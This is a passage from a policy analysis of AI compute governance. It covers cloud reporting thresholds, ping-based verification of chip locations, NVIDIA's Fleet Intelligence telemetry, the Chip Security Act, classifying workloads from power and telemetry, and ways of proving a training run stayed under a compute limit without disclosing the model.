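The calculation should err on the side of flagging customers, so it assumes that every chip ran at full speed the whole time and used 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Dividing the H100's rating of 15,800 by 8 gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

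- 3,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 6.48 million chip-hours
- 6.48 million chip-hours × 3,600 = 2.3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds
- 2.3 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations

Even under impossibly favourable conditions, the company could have performed less than half of 10²⁶ operations on these chips, so the provider does not need to report it, ask what it was doing or look at its telemetry. With 16-bit numbers and chips running at 40 per cent of capacity, the real total would be about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

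The customer's bill is not enough to decide every case. If the company had rented 10,000 chips for the same 90 days, the maximum would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, although the likely figure would be only about 3 × 10²⁵. The provider would have to report the company in the lowest range, and the regulator could ask the company what it did. Most companies in this position will not have trained a model with that much computation.

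The number of companies in this position depends on the assumptions. Under the strictest ones, a customer reaches the reporting threshold at 14 million H100-hours, or about 1,600 chips running all year. Quite a few businesses could rent that many. If the law assumed that no real workload exceeds half the maximum speed, the threshold would rise to about 3,200 chips and the register would be shorter, but an exceptionally efficient developer might escape it. The law should state this policy choice openly, because a regulator could otherwise widen the register considerably by changing a number in a technical table.

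### Splitting work to stay below the threshold

One objection to the threshold is that customers with something to hide will stay below it. They could split their work among several providers, rent through subsidiaries, or use a reseller so that the provider sees only the reseller's name.

Some of these tricks are easy to counter. Adding up use by ultimate parent catches customers who rent through openly owned subsidiaries, and a 12-month total catches those who rent in short bursts. For resellers, the duty to report has to pass down to whoever deals with the final user, which is why the November rule covers "direct or indirect access". The rule also adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s in each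 of two connected buildings.

When a customer rents from two unconnected providers, its total use is hard to track because neither provider can see what it rents from the other. Splitting a training run this way is difficult, however. The chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so a run split between distant sites slows down unless a very fast connection joins them. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but it owns both the data centres and the network between them. This obstacle will shrink as researchers find ways to train with much less traffic.

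A regulator could respond by lowering the reporting threshold. If providers had to report customers at a tenth of the main threshold, a developer would need to rent from more than ten providers to avoid being reported. But a tenth of the threshold is about 160 H100s running all year, which is within reach of many start-ups and universities. To catch a few developers that split their work, the regulator would fill the register with organisations that nobody has any reason to watch.

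Replacing company names with hashes would not solve this. Regulators could match hashes from different providers and look up only the customers whose total was too high. But the number of registered companies is limited, so anyone can hash every entry in a public register and compare the results. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the combined total would protect small customers better.

Banking law offers a less burdensome answer. American banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A compute law could likewise ban splitting work to evade the register, without requiring providers to report more customers. Investigators who learned of a scheme from an employee, a supplier or an unexplained jump in the totals would have specific grounds to request detailed records from each provider involved. Some developers would still escape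 detection, but they would need several providers, a plausible story for each, and staff willing to take part in a crime.

This works much less well for inference. Copies of a finished model can answer users from separate data centres without exchanging anything, so a Chinese company could run one on 700 H100s at each of three unrelated providers with hardly any loss of speed. The November rule is also meant to restrict inference, where its threshold is easiest to evade. Adding payment details and IP addresses to every customer's report might catch a careless company that hid its ownership, but not one that gave each provider its real name and stayed below the threshold.

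## Checking where chips are without tracking their users

A regulator can't tell from a provider's report on its customers whether the chips are still in the country the exporter named. The chips' location is a simpler fact than who rents them or why, and in principle a regulator can check it without learning anything about the work the chips do. In practice, how much else the regulator learns depends mostly on how it checks.

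### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. A US think tank proposed it for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
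3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The landmark multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of the signal and halves the result. This gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number stops an owner from replaying an old reply, and the signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km of the landmark.

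Cable detours, router delays and the time needed for signing all make the chip look farther away than it is, usually by a lot. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so manipulating the timing can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. The errors are still a problem for honest owners, because each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimated distance.

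The 500 km figure also assumes fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler who could afford a private link could reply within 5 milliseconds from up to 750 km away. That is still precise enough for many countries. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, and even the fastest possible signal would take more than 12 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds therefore can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, and the check doesn't reveal which building it is in. The check is harder in Hanoi, which is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, because a reply would have to arrive within 1 millisecond and signing alone could take longer.

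The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that supports compulsory checks, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by researchers at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Such accuracy requires a landmark close to the chip. To show that a chip is within 20 miles (32 km), the whole exchange over fibre must take no more than about a third of a millisecond.

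Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat the check by installing the key in an ordinary computer near the landmark and sending the chip anywhere. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, so the check can't distinguish a smuggled chip from a broken one. A chip can also pass every check in Malaysia while a company in Shenzhen uses it over the internet, so location checks can't replace BIS's rule on remote access. CSET expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but considers its shortcomings significant and says they have received too little attention.

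### Satellites, telemetry and inspectors

Satellite positioning works well for phones but poorly for AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that an owner can fake them. A reliable satellite fix would also identify the building, when an export-control official needs to know only the country.

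Ordinary telemetry can suggest a machine's location through its network address or a label the operator typed in, but both are easy to falsify. Telemetry also usually includes measurements of how hard the chips are working, so it gives fairly strong evidence of use but only weak evidence of location.

Inspectors can confirm exactly where a chip is, but only on the day they visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections would give an operator time to move incriminating equipment, and argues for random or very short-notice inspections. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every server. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. Checking so few chips can limit how much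 of the hall the inspector walks through.

| Method | Accuracy | Main way to cheat | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply delay | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Extract the chip's key | When the chip was online to reply |
| Satellite positioning | Metres, if the signal arrives | Fake the signal | The exact building |
| Ordinary telemetry | Often only a label or network address | Enter a false label or reroute traffic | How heavily the chips are used, and when |
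| On-site audit | Exact on the day | Move chips between visits | Whatever the inspector sees |

CSET recommends combining delay checks with inspections, and using the inspections to follow up leads. This is also better for privacy, because most sites would never need a visit.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The *Chip Security Act*, as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exports or transfers them abroad. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering.

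That text does little to protect privacy. The department could keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip, and require licence holders to supply the information. It would have to "prioritize confidentiality" only when introducing a second set of security mechanisms later. That duty doesn't cover the first location checks or the record. The text sets no date for deleting anything and doesn't define "end user", which probably means the cloud company that receives the chips but could be read broadly to include whoever rents them.

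The department would spend up to a year assessing options for the second set of mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. It would then have two years to require whichever mechanisms it judged appropriate, without another vote in Congress. The 2025 text, though concerned with chip location, could therefore lead to checks on what chips run.

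The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more careful in some respects. In the passages Rehman quotes, the department has a year to act, and periodic on-site audits are one acceptable mechanism. The mechanism has to show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", which is a narrower question than where it is. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause saying the bill doesn't require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip work only inside a set area.) That clause rules out a duty to install a remote off switch, but it alone would not prevent workload monitoring, because software that reports a chip's workload doesn't hinder its functioning.

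In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and that negotiators expected to release the defence package within days. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some form of location check is likely to become law. The provisions most worth checking in the final text are the central record and the study of workload verification.

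### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds on 30 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, though Voltgrid News points out that it gave no start date. The company said its Fleet Intelligence software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as a few large training clusters contain. It will also keep visiting customers' sites to check chips after delivery.

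The software collects far more than location. NVIDIA's published description (2026) lists each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory, as well as processor, disk and network use and the state of software containers. Customers can view graphs of these measurements for every machine. According to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, NVIDIA's cloud service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes this.

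NVIDIA says the software on the server can't change the machine's configuration and collects only telemetry and data about the machine's state, so it doesn't take code, model weights or users' requests. NVIDIA has published the source code so that customers can verify this. But a year of utilisation and network traffic data would show roughly when a company started and finished a large training run. Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment suggests that the power readings could also reveal the type of work, although Fleet Intelligence probably samples power much less finely than their probe did.

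The evidence of location looks weaker. NVIDIA's *Inventory* page says that the program on the server passes along a "compute zone", a label that groups machines by place. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide explains that the operator can set this label when enrolling the machine. An operator who then moved the server to China could leave the label unchanged. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised places, but NVIDIA's user guide and release notes describe no such measurement.

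Fleet Intelligence provides better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location. Every day or on request, the chip signs a statement about its own configuration and an NVIDIA service checks it, a procedure called remote attestation. At launch, NVIDIA supported attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 can also sign such statements, and engineers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. NVIDIA could therefore probably make its location evidence much stronger without collecting more telemetry.

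When NVIDIA presented the software in December 2025, it called the service optional and said customers would control the data. Less than a year later, it announced that a class of foreign customers would have to use the software. The new compliance programme also includes a chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and a team of former government staff who will deal with the intelligence and national security community. NVIDIA has not said that this team will see customers' telemetry, but the arrangement makes it more important to decide which records a chip maker should hold.

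### The dispute over chip tracking

Supporters of compulsory checks say they intrude very little. The checks would give only a rough location, and under the bill that Center for AI Safety campaigners favour, companies would prove where their chips are instead of the government finding out for itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that companies could choose the method that suits them. This fairly describes a narrow scheme, but the central record in the 2025 text would give the government the same information, along with the user's name.

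The chip industry first objected that the checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying this and has no written confirmation, but the H100 demonstration supports his claim that the basic technique is feasible.

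Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale because they sit inside servers, often within several layers of infrastructure. Signed replies partly solve this, since the key belongs to the chip whichever server the chip is in. Export controls also don't require tracking in real time. CSET judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Doubts about how much smuggling the checks would stop are now more persuasive than doubts about whether anyone can build them.

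Critics also warn about new security holes. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety replies that a delay check is not a backdoor, because a backdoor gives hidden, undocumented access. It adds that a software update can add the check without changing the chip. This answers the accusation of secrecy, but attackers can still probe any program that must respond to outside messages, and a faulty update could reach a very large number of machines at once. A small, public program that only signs random numbers would be much easier to secure than a full monitoring system. The list of chip locations also needs protection, since thieves and hostile governments would find it useful.

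The effect on trust abroad is harder to measure. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that BIS's new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and were adding work for customers who had already passed screening. NVIDIA's requirement may deepen that resentment because it applies only to providers outside the US. Supporters reply that verification could make exports easier, and one aim of the 2025 bill is larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Rudometkin lends this some support, since he would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. The bargain depends on Washington approving more exports in return, but the 2025 bill only asks officials to recommend ways to loosen the controls.

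Critics' most serious concern is that location checks will lead to wider monitoring, and there is good evidence for this. IAPS, which supports location verification, suggested that regulators might later use other mechanisms to lock or slow down chips in restricted places. The 2025 bill included the study of workload verification, and NVIDIA turned an optional maintenance tool into a compliance requirement within a year. Supporters can point to the later clause on kill switches and note that a delay check alone can't read a workload. Both points are correct, but neither would stop a government from adding duties once every chip had to report to a server. A law could make this harder by allowing officials to use the replies only to determine location and requiring a new vote for any check on workloads.

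### Keeping a location check from becoming a usage log

The landmark can check whether each chip's reply arrives within the time limit for the permitted country, record a pass for that month and discard the exact timing. It doesn't need to store a distance. Someone who stole these records would learn that certain chips were in permitted places, but not how busy they were.

How often the landmark checks matters more for privacy than how accurately it measures. Location verification can show when a chip is in use, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* presents as an advantage but which is a defect for a customer who wants privacy. A ping every ten minutes would show when the operator switches machines on and off, and unusually slow replies might indicate heavy load. Servers in racks rarely move, so one check a month is probably enough.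 The landmark should choose the date at random and allow two days for a reply. Two days would let an operator wait for a pause in a training run, but would give a smuggler very little time to bring thousands of servers back from another country. Monthly checks would detect a diversion later than hourly ones, but smuggled chips remain useful for years, so the delay would do little harm.

The program that answers the landmark should be separate from the software that monitors performance. NVIDIA has already done part of this. According to its release notes, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* now sends machine inventories separately from telemetry, and customers can request an inventory report that NVIDIA has digitally signed. NVIDIA could therefore offer overseas neoclouds a location-only mode that sends chip identities and signed replies but leaves data on power, utilisation and network traffic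 with the customer. This mode would serve the purpose NVIDIA gave for the requirement. If BIS also wanted the telemetry, it would have to justify that as workload monitoring.

The check also doesn't need the names of people who rent the chips, because renting a chip doesn't move it. The record should list the company that physically holds the chip, and the law should define "end user" as that company. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also keep the replies separate from NVIDIA's telemetry and sales records. Each new check can overwrite the previous result, so that no location history builds up.

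The response to a missed reply should be proportionate to what it proves. If 1 in 1,000 chips fails to answer for an innocent reason, a monthly check of 100,000 chips will produce about 100 false alarms. A second ping the next day should clear many of them, and the operator can explain most of the rest by reporting a repair or a network fault. An inspector can then ask to see the few chips still unaccounted for, by serial number. If the operator can't produce them, investigators have a specific reason to request shipping and access records for those chips, but not for anyone else's.

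## Checking workloads without reading code, data or weights

Billing records show only the maximum amount of training a customer could have done, and location checks don't show what a chip is being used for. A regulator who needs to know more has to learn something about the workload itself, which providers have promised customers not to inspect.

### What providers promise, and what hardware can guarantee

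The large cloud companies promise to stay out of customers' content, and they share the work of protecting it with their customers. Heim and colleagues describe how the provider secures the building, hardware and network, while the customer encrypts its data and decides who may use it. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can't read the files it stores, and a thief who copied the provider's disks would get only scrambled data.

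Encryption keys held by the customer don't protect a job while it runs. Chips can't train a large model on encrypted numbers at any useful speed, so the machine first decrypts the data and weights into its memory. An administrator who controls the machine could in principle copy them from there, and only the contract and the provider's internal rules forbid it.

Confidential computing closes this gap in hardware:

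1. The server's main processor sets up a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the processor. The operator's software can shut the area down but can't read it.
2. The GPU identifies itself with its built-in key and agrees on a temporary key with the protected area.
3. Code, data and weights travel to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts them behind a hardware barrier that keeps the operator's software out.
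4. The customer checks by remote attestation that the protection is on, and only then releases the keys to its data.

NVIDIA sells this feature on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and on the newer Blackwell chips, which can also encrypt traffic between GPUs. The protection slows jobs somewhat, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines how to recover the speed that language-model services lose on Blackwell. Customers no longer have to trust the provider's staff, because the provider can't inspect a protected job even if it changes its mind about doing so.

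Neither the promises nor the hardware covers everything a provider can measure. A provider could probably use its maintenance telemetry to classify a job without breaking its promise about content. Heim and colleagues distinguish three checks a provider might make: measuring how much compute a job used, classifying the job as training, inference or something else, and verifying particular facts about it, such as the kind of data it used.

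### Measuring how much work the chips did

When a company rents chips, the provider can use the bill to estimate how much computing the company does. A company that owns its chips has no rental bill, and the obvious substitute is its electricity use, because every operation takes energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter.

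The operator could hide a lot of computation because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied (zeros take less energy) and the chip's voltage. On NVIDIA's A100, 16-bit work took between 1.1 and 2.2 trillionths of a joule per operation, and 8-bit work took as little as about 0.5. An operator can therefore declare a job, run it in a way that uses less energy, and use the energy saved for something else.

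Kimpson and colleagues tried this on a chip whose declared job used about a fifth of its capacity. The hidden work came to 41 per cent of what the chip could have done at full speed in the same time, yet the total energy matched that of a run without hidden work. Their theoretical worst case was 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 because full speed is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast.

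Real AI work is harder to hide than multiplication by zero. A layer of a language model took about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive 8-bit work. An inspector can narrow the uncertainty by re-running the declared job on separate machines and measuring its energy use. That would cut the worst case to about 34 per cent, but only if the inspector also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can yet determine. Re-running a job also requires its code and data, which sacrifices the main privacy advantage of a power meter.

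### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues doubted that early results in classifying workloads would hold up in practice, because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Experiments in 2026 tested more hardware and included operators who tried to cheat.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training using nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the chip. They recorded each measurement once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. It needed varied training data, since classifiers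 trained on a single consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. When disguises of this kind were new to the classifier, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the training. Spreading disguised work over several GPUs didn't help the evader, because the traffic between the chips revealed it.

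The classifier also mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. A provider could raise the threshold to wrongly flag fewer customers, but it would then miss more training.

These results assume that nobody can falsify the measurements. That is reasonable when a provider monitors an ordinary customer, who doesn't control the machine, but an operator monitoring itself could replay readings from an innocent job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The monitor sends the GPU heavy calculations and times the answers to judge how busy it is. This reveals very little about the customer, but it also can't show what kind of work the GPU is doing.

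An inspector can avoid false readings by using their own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp, who identified workloads from the power draw of one chip, also tested four ways to disguise training. For each disguise, they trained their classifier on the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of runs for three of the disguises. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model by training a small set of extra numbers, and mixed the updates with a lot of inference. The classifier caught between 48 and 88 per cent of these runs, depending on the model. A rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

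Their software did much worse on recordings made by someone else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two published versions on new data from the same model of chip. The version trained to resist disguises classified as training every sample in which a language model was processing prompts, so a provider using it would have flagged ordinary chatbots. The other version made few such mistakes but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip.

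In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares its normal work, an inspector records the current that the chip draws while doing it, and software flags anything that looks different. The software found all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time.

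The recording has to cover several days, because a reference based on about four minutes of work flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The inspector must also make sure the operator doesn't train a model during the recording, or the software may learn to accept training and give no sign that it has failed. This method needs no code or data, but it needs a complete list of the operator's activities. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and a company testing a new product would set one off.

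A meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

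A false-alarm rate of one per cent is too high for continuous use, since testing every five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a day, which cut false alarms to about one in a thousand days. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work in each training step, still escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, it also made training take 93 per cent more compute. The results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the method in a real data centre, where other work with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

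There is less evidence that network traffic can reveal the type of workload. Heim and colleagues expected it to distinguish training from inference, but Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the difference may disappear inside a single server, because both benefit from splitting work across chips.

### Verifying particular facts about a job

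Even a perfect classifier would not settle every legal question. It would correctly label a job "training" whether the job builds a recommender system, which BIS's November rule exempts, or a language model, which the rule doesn't exempt. More detailed measurements might distinguish the two, since different models use a chip differently. Rahman and Tajdari report that a system called WAVE used 24 counters inside the chip to identify families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. But the tool that read the counters made jobs take at least 13 times as long, a delay customers would not accept for routine monitoring.

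A regulator may also want to know things that a power trace doesn't show, such as whether a developer trained on biological sequences or ran a required safety test before releasing a model. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not verify such facts without seeing the customer's code or data, and suggested confidential computing as a way around this.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an inspector might check a workload without reading its code, data or weights. When a customer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Trusted software on the same machine checks the declaration and can confirm, for example, the result of a safety test. The inspector receives a certificate and never sees the model. A dishonest customer could hide the certificate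 for a job it wants to conceal, so the inspector also needs a way to find chips doing work that is not covered by the certificates received. Power measurements could help, even if they are too crude to identify the model.

### What the signals also give away

Security researchers studied these signals as a way to steal models before anyone proposed using them for regulation. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that recovered the design of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical emissions such as magnetic fields. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on covert compute, add that a program running on the same machine as a model can reveal its design through power and performance counters.

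Users' words can leak too. Many language models are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. Which parts a model uses depends on the text, and researchers have reconstructed what users wrote from a record of those choices. A monitor installed to detect training could therefore collect information about the patients and chatbot users whose data passes through the chips.

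The risk depends heavily on how detailed the signal is. A chatbot can produce dozens of words in a second, so one power reading per second blurs them together. A probe that takes ten million readings a second is much riskier and may be unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well using only one in every 256 readings.

Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second measurements privacy-preserving because they contain no code, weights or data. This is fair for users' text but less so for trade secrets, because the readings can reveal the timing of training runs and, through memory use across a cluster, a model's rough size.

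### When confidentiality blinds the monitor

Measures that protect customers also take evidence away from monitors. NVIDIA switches off its chips' performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to spy on the job. Encrypted links between GPUs hide the content of their traffic, leaving only its volume and timing visible. Much of the software that reads the chip's other measurements moves into the customer's protected area, where the provider can't check it. An outside power meter still works, but shielding and power smoothing could weaken its signal. Data centres already have a reason to install smoothing equipment, because power swings from large training runs strain the electricity grid.

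No monitor can fully escape this conflict, but some need much less information than others.

| Approach | What the monitor learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the building | When somebody inside is probably training | Which customer it is; training behind batteries that smooth the load |
| Once-a-second readings, classified on site | A label for each large job | New disguises; false readings from a dishonest operator |
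| Comparison with declared work | Every kind of work the operator does | Training that the inspector recorded as normal work |
| Check run by the customer | The answer to one question | Jobs the customer leaves out |

For rented chips, the best starting point is for the provider to classify workloads on site. The provider already has most of the readings and has little reason to help a customer cheat. It need check only the few customers whose bills show that they could have crossed the reporting threshold, and only the resulting label needs to leave the site. If the label contradicts what the customer declared, the provider can ask for an explanation before telling the regulator.

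Deleting the readings immediately would protect trade secrets, but a customer whom the software wrongly flagged could not then prove the mistake. The customer could instead keep the readings for a few months while the provider kept only a hash of them. In a dispute, the customer could produce the readings to be checked against the hash.

This arrangement doesn't suit a developer that runs its own data centre, because the developer would be classifying itself. A better first check there is a power meter for the whole building, controlled by the inspector, which doesn't expose individual users. The meter can't distinguish between customers, but this matters less because the developer may be the only customer. If the developer has declared only inference and the meter shows a power pattern typical of training, the inspector has a specific reason to ask for more information. Customers who use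 confidential computing on rented chips are harder to check. The provider can still meter their power, but any further checks must be ones that the customer runs and someone else can trust.

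## Proving compliance while disclosing as little as possible

A customer that runs its own checks can keep its code, data and weights private, but a regulator then needs a reason to believe the result. Suppose a developer has trained a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and wants to prove that the training run stayed below a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the operations used is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model trains on). With 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit. Meta published these figures, but most leading developers keep theirs secret and would want the regulator to learn only that the total is below 10²⁶.

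Three methods could prove compliance while disclosing little. Remote attestation relies on protected hardware, committed training records rely on random spot checks, and zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a program on the developer's own machines counts the operations, and the hardware signs a statement showing which program did the counting. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the procedure for a public agency that wants to prove which AI model scored a grant application without revealing the model. For a training run, it would work like this:

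1. The regulator and the developer agree on a counting program, and the regulator notes its hash.
2. When the program starts in a protected area of the machine, the processor hashes the program and its settings. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The regulator sends a new random number, as in a location check.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built in.
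5. The regulator checks that the manufacturer's certificates cover the key, that the measurement matches the agreed hash, and that the random number is the right one.
6. When training ends, the program signs the statement "below 10²⁶ operations" and releases nothing else.

A large run uses thousands of chips, so the program also has to add up their counts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a small extra processor into a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. These processors would exchange signed messages and jointly certify that a model took less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses, among other components, counters that can only go up. Without such a counter, an operator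 could erase part of the count by restarting the program from an old copy.

Companies already sell processors that can attest to their software, but methods for producing a trustworthy count across a whole training cluster are still only proposals. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Attestation proves which program started, but not that the program counts correctly. If a bug made the program skip 8-bit operations, the regulator would receive a wrong answer with a valid signature. Publishing the source code would let outsiders look for such bugs. The regulator also has to trust the manufacturer not to misuse its signing keys or let them be stolen, because anyone who holds them could sign false statements. Relying on the manufacturer may be acceptable to an American regulator checking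 American chips, but much less so to a government that regards the manufacturer's country as a rival.

Physical access is another weakness, because an owner with unlimited time to handle a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit (2023) argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find afterwards. The regulator would then need to examine only a random sample of chips.

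### Committed training records

Shavit's own proposal adds a record that the regulator can test. While a model trains, software built into each chip pauses the work at random moments, hashes the part of the weights then in memory, and stores the hash where the owner can't change it. The developer separately saves the training data in order, the settings, and regular full copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

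At first, the regulator receives only hashes of this record, so the developer reveals almost nothing but can't substitute another record later. Mixing a secret random number into each hash would stop the regulator from testing guesses, for example by hashing a well-known book to see whether the developer trained on it.

To check the record, the regulator picks some segments, each from one checkpoint to the next. The developer loads the weights and data for these segments into a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It can then calculate the operations for the whole run from the record and report to the regulator only whether the total is below the limit.

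**How many segments to check.** If 1 per cent of the segments are false, a regulator who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. Each randomly chosen segment is genuine with a probability of 0.99, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many segments the run has. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the regulator would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

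Dividing the run into more segments means that each check repeats less of it, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. With 1,000 checkpoints, the developer has to store 810 terabytes, and 300 checks repeat 30 per cent of the run. With 100,000 checkpoints, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the run, but the copies take up 81,000 terabytes. Training software also keeps other numbers alongside the weights, which would increase the storage further.

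Random checks are unlikely to catch a false record confined to one segment. A developer could train secretly for two months between two checkpoints and record the gap as an ordinary segment. If the run has 100,000 segments, 300 random checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. The regulator should therefore always check the segments in which the weights changed most.

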